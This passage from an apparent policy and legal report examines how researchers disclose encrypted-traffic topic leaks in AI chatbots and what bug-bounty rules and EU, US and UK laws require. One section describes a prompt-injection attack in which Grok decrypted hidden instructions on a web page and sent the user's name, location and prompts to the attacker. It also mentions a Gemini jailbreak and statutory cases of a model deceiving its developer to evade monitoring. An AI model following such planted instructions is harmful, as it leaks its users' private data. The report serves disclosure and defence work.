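OpenAI paid a bounty for the token-length report, which is better evidence that its rules cover this research than the wording of those rules. But OpenAI (2025) says it will "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues", so its customers are unlikely to see a public identifier for a traffic leak. This policy seems to conflict with the CVE Program's ban on refusing an identifier solely because a flaw is in a cloud service, although "generally" allows OpenAI to make exceptions.

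Severity affects the reward too. xAI asks researchers to include a CVSS rating, and pays $250 to $750 for a low-severity flaw and $1,000 to $3,000 for a medium one. Whisper Leak could fall into either band, depending on how seriously the assessor takes the exposure of a conversation's topic, and xAI makes the final decision.

### Security flaw or model behaviour?

A traffic leak belongs in the security channel, because it doesn't depend on the model writing anything it shouldn't. Choosing the wrong channel can waste a researcher's time and also limit what they can disclose, since Anthropic requires everyone who joins its model-safety bounty to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

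OpenAI's safety channel could be a useful second option. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It is mainly for AI-specific problems, such as attackers tricking agents into harmful actions, but OpenAI will also consider other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Padding is such a step. If the security team decided a traffic leak was not a vulnerability, the researcher could reasonably ask the safety team to look at it.

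Some flaws don't clearly belong to either channel. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack that hides encrypted instructions on a web page. When a user asks xAI's assistant, Grok, to summarise the page, Grok decrypts and follows the instructions, sending the attacker the user's name, approximate location and prompts from the conversation. This is a prompt injection, in which a model treats outside text as instructions. xAI directs reports of prompt injection to its model-safety team, but theft of user data is also a classic security problem.

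Adversa AI, a security company, says it reported the flaw to xAI on 3 June 2026, both directly and through HackerOne. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no timetable for a fix. Adversa wrote again on 4 and 10 August and received no response. The attack still worked on 19 August, and Adversa published its findings the next day without the working instructions.

By this account, the flaw remained open for at least 11 weeks after the report. The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* (2026) attributes the dates and the August retest to Adversa, which sells a product that blocks such attacks, so the article does not independently confirm them. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted*, from Ars Technica, also reports that Grok was still leaking data when the article appeared. SpaceX, which acquired xAI earlier that year, did not respond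 to The Register's request, and xAI does not seem to have replied publicly or announced a fix since. The company has since changed its name, and Dent (2026) calls it SpaceXSI in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*.

xAI had fixed Whisper Leak much faster, but padding a stream is far easier than stopping prompt injection. It had also disagreed with researchers about data leaks before. Willison, in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, quotes the finder of several earlier Grok flaws, who answered xAI's questions for weeks before the company closed every report as "Informational".

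Adversa used a related technique to make Google's Gemini produce forbidden content, but did not report it because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks (ways around a model's safety rules). An exclusion can therefore stop a company from learning about a flaw. A researcher who thought the TLS exclusion covered traffic analysis might also decide not to report a finding.

### Rules that fit the experiments badly

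Bounty rules suit researchers who stop once they have proved that a flaw exists. Anthropic tells researchers not to exploit a flaw beyond what is "minimally required" to prove it, and not to use tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic". It doesn't define "substantial". The main Whisper Leak experiment required more than 20,000 requests per model, which is a lot for one customer, though very little for a large service.

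A few thousand chats can show that a leak exists, but it takes well over 100,000 to show that an eavesdropper could reliably pick out a rare topic. A researcher who strictly follows the "minimally required" rule will run only a small test, and the provider can then dismiss the danger as theoretical.

Anthropic also forbids researchers to "retain any data that you collect". The company probably means other people's data, but read literally, the rule also covers recordings of a researcher's own chats, which others need to check the results. Participants in the bounty programme must put their HackerOne name in every request. This helps Anthropic distinguish them from attackers, but it also makes their test traffic recognisable, so they can't test a fix unannounced.

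OpenAI's 2024 rules are easier to follow. Researchers may test only their own accounts, and if a flaw exposes other people's data, they must stop testing and delete that data. A study of one's own chats meets these conditions, and so does a test for a shared cache if the researcher owns both accounts. For a large study of Anthropic's models, the safest course is to ask the company first, which Anthropic invites researchers to do in its rules.

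The limits on publication could cause problems when a company rejects or ignores a report. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing, but it asks them to tell nobody until it confirms in writing, and it sets no date after which they may publish without that confirmation. X's rule is simpler because researchers can publish once a report is closed, and X closes a report when it rejects it. A researcher who publishes earlier loses any claim to a reward, and Adversa may have lost its claim this way.

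A ban on telling third parties would seriously hinder researchers who find a leak that affects many companies. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, avoids this problem by asking researchers to report such a flaw separately to each affected AI company. Anthropic promises never to restrict those reports, but OpenAI's 2024 rules require researchers to keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorises their release.

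The promised response times are short, but they cover only the first reply, not the fix. Anthropic promises to respond within three days, so another delay like the one in 2024, when it did not answer Weiss and colleagues for six weeks, would at least breach its own policy.

### Legal risk at each step of a study

Researchers face little legal risk in recording their own chats. US federal wiretap law allows a party to a communication to record it, although some states require everyone's consent. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, but traffic analysis leaves the encryption intact. Section 1201 is more relevant if a researcher has to defeat protections in a provider's app to see how it packages text, though an exemption for good-faith security research may apply.

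Sending thousands of automated queries can breach a provider's terms of service. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, warn that these terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that broad readings of them deter researchers. Collecting data through an API, as McDonald and Bar Or did, is easier to defend than running a script on a chatbot's website, because companies build APIs for automated requests.

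Breaking the terms is less likely to be a crime. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed their access merely by using it for an improper purpose. It left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. According to CyberScoop, the Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research. That policy guides federal prosecutors, but it doesn't stop a company from suing, and the department could withdraw it.

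Training a classifier raises a different contractual issue, because AI companies commonly forbid customers from using a model's output to build a competing model. The Whisper Leak classifiers do not compete with chatbots. Weiss and colleagues came closer to what this rule forbids by training a language model on an assistant's phrasing, though that model was hardly a competitor either.

A researcher is probably more likely to lose an account than to face a lawsuit. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A ban halfway through a traffic study could prevent the researcher from comparing traffic before and after a fix.

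Observing other people's traffic is much riskier. US wiretap law protects the contents of a communication, which it defines to include "any information concerning the substance, purport, or meaning". A court could plausibly treat what the attack infers from packet sizes as contents, even though the sizes themselves look like metadata, because the attack is meant to extract meaning from them. A separate statute restricts devices that record routing and signalling information.

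European law is clearer on this point. The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects traffic data as well as content, and outsiders generally need the users' consent to record either. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies when the data relate to an identifiable person, and it sets stricter conditions for data on subjects such as health and political opinions. A researcher who wants realistic traffic should therefore recruit volunteers and record only their devices, because capturing everything on a café's Wi-Fi would include people who never agreed.

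Some European countries protect researchers by law. In Portugal and Belgium, this protection does not depend on the company's consent. Portugal amended its cybercrime law in December 2025 so that good-faith researchers can avoid punishment for otherwise illegal access or interception. They must report the flaw promptly to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority, do no more than necessary to find it, and seek no profit beyond their normal pay. They must also delete the data they obtained within ten days of the fix, which could make it difficult to test the fix against the original recordings. The exemption does not excuse breaches of data-protection law. Belgium has had a similar protection since 2023, but researchers who rely on it need the national cybersecurity centre's agreement before they publish.

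### What a company's promise is worth

HackerOne offers companies two standard safe-harbour statements. Its Gold Standard covers research on conventional systems such as websites, APIs and infrastructure, and applies to new programmes by default. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) added a statement for AI research, which companies must opt into. It covers tests of how a model behaves, so the Gold Standard matters more for traffic leaks. Neither statement changes which flaws a programme accepts.

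HackerOne recommends that a safe harbour apply to all good-faith research, that the company not be the only judge of good faith, and that it not withdraw protection afterwards. Anthropic's promise does not meet the second condition, because it covers only people who, in Anthropic's "sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow its policy. Anthropic will generally presume good faith if researchers follow its research guidelines, but these include the vague limits on traffic and on keeping data. Longpre and Appel propose instead that a company take no legal action unless it has evidence that a researcher broke the rules.

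OpenAI's 2024 rules state that researchers are "authorized to perform testing" in line with the policy, which matters because authorisation is central to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Anthropic promises not to take legal action but does not call the research authorised. X gives neither assurance in its rules, and warns that accessing other users' private information "may result in additional steps being taken". xAI adds that researchers take part at their own risk and can recover no more than $200 from the company.

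It is hard to tell how widely AI companies have adopted HackerOne's statements. HackerOne names General Motors, John Deere, the US Postal Service and the UK Ministry of Defence as offering safe harbour, but none of these runs a major chatbot. HackerOne's record for Anthropic's earlier disclosure programme, now closed, shows the Gold Standard. The May 2026 record for the bounty programme that replaced it has blank fields for both statements, which may mean only that nobody filled them in.

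Even a broad promise not to sue binds only the company that makes it. Prosecutors can still bring charges, and people whose traffic a researcher recorded can still complain. When a chat passes through a relay such as OpenRouter, the model provider can't authorise tests of the relay's systems. A company that promises not to sue can still close the researcher's account.

In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets support a copyright exemption for good-faith AI research and ask the Justice Department to extend its protection for security research to AI research. The US Copyright Office declined to recommend such an exemption in October 2024, partly because it attributed researchers' difficulties more to companies' terms and account controls than to copyright law. Traffic analysis needs these reforms less than jailbreak research does,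 because it already looks like ordinary security research.

Clear authorisation can also help the company. HackerOne points out that some privacy laws are unclear about what counts as a reportable data breach, and that prior authorisation may help a company show that a researcher's test was not one.

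## When does EU law require a report to the authorities?

Suppose a company offers a chatbot in the EU through a website and a phone app, and sells access to the same model through an API. A researcher shows the company that an eavesdropper can infer the topics of its chats from encrypted traffic. The company's engineers confirm the leak, but nobody has found any sign that an attacker has used it.

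On the most natural reading of each law, the company doesn't have to report the leak to any authority. Several laws do require it to deal with the leak, and one may require it to warn its users.

Some of these laws are changing, and two separate reforms share the name "Digital Omnibus". The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, was published on 24 July 2026 and is in force. The other reform would change the rules on data protection, privacy and cyber reporting. Member states agreed a negotiating position on it on 21 October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks with the European Parliament were still ahead. The existing rules in those areas therefore still apply.

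### Is an unexploited leak a data breach?

The GDPR applies because the chats relate to identifiable people. The company knows its account holders, and an internet provider knows its subscribers. A chat's topic can be sensitive data even if an eavesdropper has only inferred it. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information revealing someone's sexual orientation gets the same special protection whether it does so directly or indirectly.

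Article 32 requires the company to keep personal data secure whether or not anyone is attacking it. The company must choose measures that suit the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost, and must test them regularly. Random padding is cheap and several competitors already use it, so a company whose own tests show a serious leak would struggle to justify doing nothing. Doing nothing is easier to justify if the company's traffic reveals much less, as Amazon's did in the Whisper Leak tests.

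In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court held that an organisation has to prove its security was adequate, although a successful attack doesn't by itself prove otherwise. A company that declines to fix a leak therefore needs a record of its tests and reasons. Article 32 doesn't require it to send this record to anyone, although a data-protection authority can ask for it.

The notification rules in Articles 33 and 34 of the GDPR apply only to a "personal data breach", defined as a breach of security "leading to" the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. As far as anyone knows, none of these has happened. The researcher recorded only their own chats, so the test exposed nobody else's data.

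The disclosure has arguably already happened, because the company has been sending revealing packet sizes to every network that carries its traffic. Similarly, a company that leaves a customer database open on the web may have to treat this as a breach before anyone proves that a stranger copied the data. But anyone who finds an open database can read it, whereas packet sizes reveal a topic only if somebody records them and runs a trained classifier.

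The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, discusses a similar uncertainty in its guidelines on breaches. A company that loses an unencrypted USB stick often can't tell whether anyone has read it, but must still report the loss because it no longer has the data. A traffic leak involves no such loss, so an unexploited leak is better seen as a weakness under Article 32 and not yet a breach. No court seems to have ruled on this.

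When the company sells API access, however, its business customers usually decide why and how to process the chats, which makes them "controllers" and the company their "processor". A processor must tell controllers about breaches and help them meet their own security duties. A hospital, for example, can hardly secure its chat assistant if the model company doesn't tell it about a confirmed leak. So the duty to help arguably requires the company to tell its customers about the leak, even though it has no breach to report.

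The pending reform would make breach reports rarer. The law firm Taylor Wessing says that controllers must currently notify the authority of a breach "likely to result in a risk" to people, and that the proposal would raise the threshold to a "high risk". It would also extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*. Neither change would affect this case. White reports that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data, so its position wouldn't remove these chats from the GDPR's scope either.

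### Confidentiality of communications

The preamble to the ePrivacy Directive lists the time and volume of a communication as examples of the traffic data that the Directive protects. An eavesdropper records similar data in these attacks. The Directive defines a communication as an exchange between "parties", so a chat with a machine over an ordinary internet connection probably qualifies.

An internet provider that sorted its subscribers by chat topic without their consent would therefore break the rules. However, member states can restrict this protection for national security and criminal investigations, within limits set by the Court of Justice.

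The Directive prohibits eavesdropping but probably doesn't require the chatbot company to report a leak. Its security and notification rules, in Article 4, apply to electronic communications services, which include internet providers and, since December 2020, messaging apps. EU law defines a messaging service as one that lets people exchange information with each other. A chatbot probably falls outside that definition because its users exchange information with a language model rather than another person. An assistant inside a messaging app is a harder case because Article 4 applies to the app.

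This classification matters because Article 4 requires a service to tell its subscribers about a "particular risk" of a breach of network security, even if no breach has occurred. A messaging company that learned of a leak in its built-in assistant might therefore have to warn its subscribers, though not report the leak to an authority. Bird & Bird note that the pending reform would repeal the Directive's security and notification rules.

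### The app is covered, but the website usually isn't

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that companies supply on the EU market. Whether a chatbot is such a product depends on how people access it. The European Commission adopted guidance on this in July 2026. The law firm Orrick, in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), explains that the guidance isn't binding and that it covers software users obtain and run on their own systems. Software that runs remotely is usually not covered.

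Another law firm's summary, Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, lists browser extensions and user-installed phone apps as examples of products. A web application that people reach only through a browser is not a product unless it supports the functionality of another product. The company's phone app is therefore subject to the Act, but its website probably isn't, even if both show the same chats from the same servers.

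The app also brings some of the company's servers under the Cyber Resilience Act. The Act treats "remote data processing" as part of a product if the manufacturer designed the software, or is responsible for it, and the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it. The Act gives the example of a phone app that needs an API or database from its manufacturer. A chat app can't work without replies, so the software that generates and streams them seems to qualify. The leak arises in that software, because it determines the packet sizes.

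When another developer builds an app on the company's API, that developer is the app's manufacturer under the Act. The Act leaves out cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, so the model company's API is probably not part of the developer's product, but the developer's own server is. *NetEcho* found that such servers can strip out the model company's padding before they pass the text on. The developer would be responsible for the leak on that last connection, and may not know about it.

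Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). They report through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which passes the information to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT). A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if "reliable evidence" shows that a malicious actor used it against somebody's system without permission. The company has no such evidence. According to the Act's preamble, flaws found through good-faith testing should also not be subject to mandatory reporting.

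The definition of a severe incident is broader, and includes an incident that is only "capable of" damaging a product's ability to protect sensitive data. Learning about a flaw is not an incident, because an incident is an event that compromises data or systems, though someone could argue that a confirmed leak meets the "capable of" wording. The preamble also links severe incidents to the manufacturer's development, production or maintenance processes, and gives the example of an attacker who slips malicious code into the channel for security updates.

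Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. New products will then have to protect the confidentiality of the data they transmit, and manufacturers may not put them on the market with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is "exploitable" if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". The uncertainty over Whisper Leak's false alarms, which currently affects how severe the leak looks, could then affect whether a company may release a new chat app in the EU.

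### Hosted services under NIS2

NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of organisations that provide important services, covers many of the hosted services that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. It covers cloud computing services from companies that are at least medium-sized, and the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act describes these services as including software as a service. NIS2 doesn't mention chatbots, but an API for running models fits the cloud computing category well. A consumer chat website probably counts too, since people use it as software over the internet, but this is less certain.

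A company subject to NIS2 must report significant incidents to its national CSIRT or another competent authority. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, an incident is an event that compromises data or services, so an unexploited leak doesn't qualify. Companies may voluntarily report a "near miss", which NIS2 defines as an event that could have compromised data but did not.

The company may still have to inform its users, because Article 23 requires companies, where applicable, to tell those who might be affected by a "significant cyber threat" about any measures they can take in response. A threat qualifies if it could have a severe impact by causing considerable damage, including non-material damage. A leak that could show a government which of its citizens ask about political dissent might well meet this test.

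A company could, for example, tell its users to avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks, as Microsoft advises. If it fixed its servers within days, it could reasonably conclude that users no longer needed to do anything. If it decided not to fix them, its failure to warn users would be harder to justify, because their own precautions would be their only protection.

The Commission has also issued detailed security rules under NIS2 for cloud companies and some other digital businesses. When such a company learns of a vulnerability, it must plan how to mitigate it if the potential impact justifies this, and otherwise document why it needs no repair. Any provider that was subject to these rules and declined to act on Whisper Leak should therefore have a written explanation. The rules don't require the provider to publish it or show it to the researcher.

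NIS2 also requires each member state to make one of its CSIRTs a coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. The coordinator can help a researcher and a company agree on a publication date, but neither has to involve it.

According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the pending reform would keep the existing triggers and deadlines but send notifications through a single EU portal.

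### Does protecting a model include protecting its users' traffic?

The AI Act has separate cybersecurity rules for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. A chatbot can be high-risk if its provider intends it for certain uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit, but it isn't high-risk by default.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. It mainly covers attackers who try to change how a system behaves, for example by tampering with its training data. An eavesdropper doesn't change the system's behavior, but Article 15 also mentions "confidentiality attacks", which a court could read to include traffic analysis. This has little practical effect yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI built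 into regulated products.

When those rules apply, the Cyber Resilience Act could make the answer clearer. A high-risk system that is also a product under that Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and its manufacturer documents this. Those requirements include keeping transmitted data confidential, so a manufacturer that took this route for a recruitment assistant supplied as an app would have to protect the app's traffic.

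The duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires an adequate level of cybersecurity for "the model" and its "physical infrastructure", but it most likely does not require a company to protect its users' traffic. The preamble lists dangers such as model theft, unauthorised access and circumvention of safety measures. These all involve someone gaining control of the model or getting it to misbehave, and a person who reads packet sizes does neither. One could still argue that Article 55 covers traffic leaks, because the streaming software runs on the same servers as the model.

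The Code of Practice is a voluntary document that companies can use to show that they comply. Its security commitments are also mainly about stopping people from stealing or releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But the Code lists bug bounties for public-facing systems among the possible security measures, which could help a researcher get a company to consider a report of a traffic leak. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code, and xAI signed its safety and security chapter, so all four companies with named Whisper Leak fixes have accepted these commitments.

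Both sets of AI rules also require reports of serious incidents, including any incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death, serious harm to health or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right, but it seems strained to treat the leak as a serious AI incident on that basis, even if it breached Article 32 of the GDPR. The model and the streaming software are working as designed, and the same reasoning would turn almost every security lapse at a chatbot company into an AI incident. Users also don't need this reading to have legal protection, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive fully in force.

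### The duties side by side

| Law | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Controller | Data-protection authority | 72 hours | No report, but Article 32 still requires adequate security |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Breach likely to cause a high risk | Controller | People affected | Without undue delay | No notice |
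| ePrivacy Directive | Personal data breach at a communications service | Internet provider or messaging service | National authority | 24 hours where feasible | Probably doesn't apply to the chatbot |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Actively exploited vulnerability | Manufacturer of the app | CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix is available | No report |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Severe incident | Manufacturer of the app | CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a month later | No report |
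| NIS2 | Significant incident | Cloud company | CSIRT or other authority | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a month later | No report |
| NIS2 | Significant cyber threat | Cloud company | Users who might be affected | Without undue delay | Possible warning |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | Provider of the system | Market surveillance authority | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | No report, and the rules don't apply yet |
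| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Serious incident | Provider of the model | EU AI Office | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the Code) | No report |

### If someone has exploited the leak

Now suppose a journalist sends the company internal files from a surveillance firm. The files show that the firm recorded traffic inside a European internet provider's network and labelled thousands of the company's users by chat topic. The company's engineers confirm that the files are genuine.

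Under the GDPR, the company now almost certainly has a personal data breach, even if nobody broke into its systems and the recording took place on someone else's network. The GDPR's definition includes unauthorised access to data in transmission, and the company decided how to send the data. The company has 72 hours to notify the authority. If it has no establishment in the EU, the European Data Protection Board expects it to notify the authority of every member state where affected people live.

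The company would probably have to tell its users as well, because exposure of their questions about health or politics is likely to put some of them at high risk. The GDPR's exception for data that encryption has made unintelligible to outsiders wouldn't apply, since the firm worked out the topics without decrypting anything. If the company doesn't know which users the firm recorded, it can make a public announcement instead of contacting each person.

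The Cyber Resilience Act now requires a report about the phone app, but not about the website. The company must make this report even if it has known about the leak since 2025. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer must report an older vulnerability if it first learns after 11 September 2026 that someone has exploited it. The company must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. If it doesn't do so in time, the CSIRT can inform them.

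The answer would be less clear if the internet provider had done the eavesdropping. The Act's definition requires exploitation "in a system without permission of the system owner", and an internet provider owns its network, so the chat company could claim that the definition doesn't fit. A better reading is that the relevant system is the chat service or the user's phone, because the preamble refers to a security breach that affects the manufacturer's users. If a government agency did the eavesdropping under its own country's law, the chat company would also have to decide whether to call the agency a "malicious actor".

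Under NIS2, the leak becomes a significant incident, because the Commission's rules for cloud companies include any case in which a suspected malicious action compromises the confidentiality of the data they handle, regardless of how many users are affected. The analysis under the AI Act hardly changes, because the eavesdropper still hasn't interfered with the model. If the exposure led to someone's death or serious injury, the company would have a stronger reason to report a serious incident, but it could still argue that the AI system itself had not malfunctioned.

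Orrick notes that the Commission wants companies to interpret "becoming aware" under the Cyber Resilience Act consistently with the GDPR and NIS2 guidance, under which it means reasonable certainty after a short investigation. If the engineers reached that certainty at 9 a.m. on a Monday, the company would have to send early warnings under the Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. By 9 a.m. on Thursday, it would have to send fuller notifications under both laws and a breach report under the GDPR. The pending reform would move the GDPR deadline to Friday, but the company would still have to report because this breach would meet even the reform's higher threshold.

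These duties begin only when the company learns of the eavesdropping, which it is unlikely to detect by itself because passive eavesdropping leaves nothing in its logs. A customer complaint or a media report can start the reporting period under the Cyber Resilience Act, as Addleshaw Goddard point out, but manufacturers don't have to search their older products for signs of exploitation. An eavesdropper could therefore exploit the leak for years without the company having to report it.

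## What do the United States, the United Kingdom and China require?

Under American or British law, a company probably wouldn't have to tell any authority about a leak with no known victims. Chinese law requires a company that supplies software in China to report a flaw to the government within two days of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it.

### What American providers promise their users

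The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. The nearest substitute is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses it against companies with poor security, but Section 5 doesn't require anyone to report a flaw to the FTC.

A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, whatever the company intended. A provider whose service leaks can truthfully say "We encrypt your chats in transit", but not "Nobody on your network can tell what you are discussing". If it leaves the second claim on its website after its own engineers have confirmed the leak, it risks enforcement action. In 2020, the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption while holding keys that could unlock its customers' meetings.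 A chat provider's claim about encryption would more likely be accurate but incomplete, which is harder to challenge.

Two cases from 2014 are closer to a traffic leak. The apps of the ticket seller Fandango and the credit-score company Credit Karma skipped a security check, so an attacker on the same Wi-Fi network could impersonate the companies' servers. Both companies had told users that their data was secure. The FTC's complaints focused on what an attacker could have done, and both companies settled. A researcher had warned Fandango through its customer-service form, but an automated system mistook the message for a password-reset request and marked it as resolved. The FTC included this in its complaint, so ignoring a researcher can count against a company even though no general law requires a reply.

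The FTC could also call the leak unfair. It would have to show that the leak causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Users can't see the leak and padding adds little expense, so the company would mostly dispute the injury. In 2017, a federal judge dismissed an unfairness claim against the router maker D-Link because the FTC had not identified anyone whose data had been accessed or misused. The judge let some of the deception claims continue. An unfairness case over an unexploited chat leak would have the same weakness, so the FTC's case would probably depend more on what the provider has said about its security than on the leak itself.

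### Health data and breach laws

The main US health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. It doesn't protect a person who asks a general chatbot about a rash. If a hospital builds an assistant on an AI company's API and sends patient data through it, the AI company becomes the hospital's "business associate" and HIPAA applies to both.

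Both must then assess the risks to patient data, including any confirmed leak, and guard the data against unauthorised access during transmission. They have to notify patients and the health department only after a breach, meaning that someone has improperly acquired, accessed, used or disclosed the data. HIPAA also exempts "secured" data from this duty, and the department's guidance accepts standard TLS encryption as a way to secure data in transit. A hospital could therefore argue that even if an eavesdropper exploited a leak to infer a patient's diagnosis, it needs to notify no one, because the eavesdropper never decrypted anything. It is unclear whether the department would accept this argument.

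Some health apps outside HIPAA come under the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule. It covers electronic health records that can draw on several sources, so a chatbot that combines a user's medical records with fitness tracker data might qualify. This rule also requires notification only after a breach.

Every US state has its own breach law, and most would not cover this leak even if somebody exploited it. California's law applies when an unauthorised person acquires unencrypted personal information, which generally means a name together with data such as a medical detail or a social security number. An eavesdropper who links an internet address to a probable topic has not acquired a name or a medical record from the company. The GDPR defines personal data much more broadly, so the company could have to notify users in France but not in California about the same eavesdropping.

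Federal incident-reporting rules don't help much either. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in important sectors to report major incidents within 72 hours. The duty depends on a detailed rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which missed its October 2025 deadline. The rule can't cover events that "imminently, but not actually" jeopardise information, because the Act excludes them. US-listed companies must disclose material cybersecurity incidents to investors, but this duty also requires an incident, not just a flaw.

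A company can still voluntarily report a leak to the government. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives legal protection to companies that share information about threats, including security vulnerabilities. That protection may soon lapse. In September 2026, the newsletter CyberEyeQ reported that a stopgap had extended the "cyber info-sharing law", presumably this Act, only until 11 December.

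### Could a privacy leak be a "critical safety incident"?

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents". The statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define these incidents in the same four ways:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
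- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A traffic leak doesn't fit any of these, even after someone exploits it. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. If a government used a leak to identify and kill 60 dissidents, the harm would be large enough, but the second requirement wouldn't be met because the model would only have answered questions.

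Lawmakers in both states considered broader definitions. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Missing padding could be called a failed control, but the failure also had to be evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", which again meant mass casualties or enormous damage.

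The reporting deadline is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's law is already in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Members of the public can file reports in both states, so a researcher could report a traffic leak. However, the researcher would have to explain on the form why the leak qualifies, and would have no good explanation. Both states exempt companies' reports from public-records requests and plan to publish only anonymised summaries.

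New York could add to these duties without a new law. A new office in the state's financial regulator can require additional reporting "to facilitate safety and transparency", according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Given that purpose, the office seems more likely to ask about dangerous model behaviour than about packet sizes.

### The United Kingdom's unfinished bill

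The UK kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, so the company has much the same data-protection duties there, and an unexploited leak probably isn't a reportable breach. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since changed parts of UK privacy law, and *Cyber_Bytes*, a newsletter from the law firm RPC, reports that most of these changes took effect on 5 February 2026. The changes did not affect when a company must report a breach, but they require companies to handle privacy complaints and acknowledge them within 30 days, so a user who has read about a leak can at least demand a response.

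The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes guidance on receiving vulnerability reports. It asks people who find a flaw to contact the system's owner first, and it takes reports itself mainly about government services. Neither the researcher nor the company has to tell the NCSC about a leak in a private chatbot. The UK does require makers of consumer connected devices to publish a contact for security reports and say when they will reply. This rule would cover a smart speaker with a built-in AI assistant but not a chat website.

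The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would expand the UK's incident-reporting rules, is not yet law, but Parliament is close to finishing it. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the bill returns to the Lords on 7 December. After it passes, the government plans to phase in the duties and consult on technical thresholds, according to MLex's *UK implementation plans for cyber bill include phased new duties* (2026).

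The bill would require a company to send the regulator and the NCSC an initial report within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. The company would then have to identify and notify the customers likely to have been harmed.

It isn't clear that a chatbot would be covered. Comms Council UK (2026) lists the regulated digital services as online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. The company's API looks like cloud computing, but the chat website is harder to classify. In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to find out whether the definition already included language models. Their proposal is in an August list of amendments, the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The question was still open at that point,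 and the list doesn't record how Parliament answered it.

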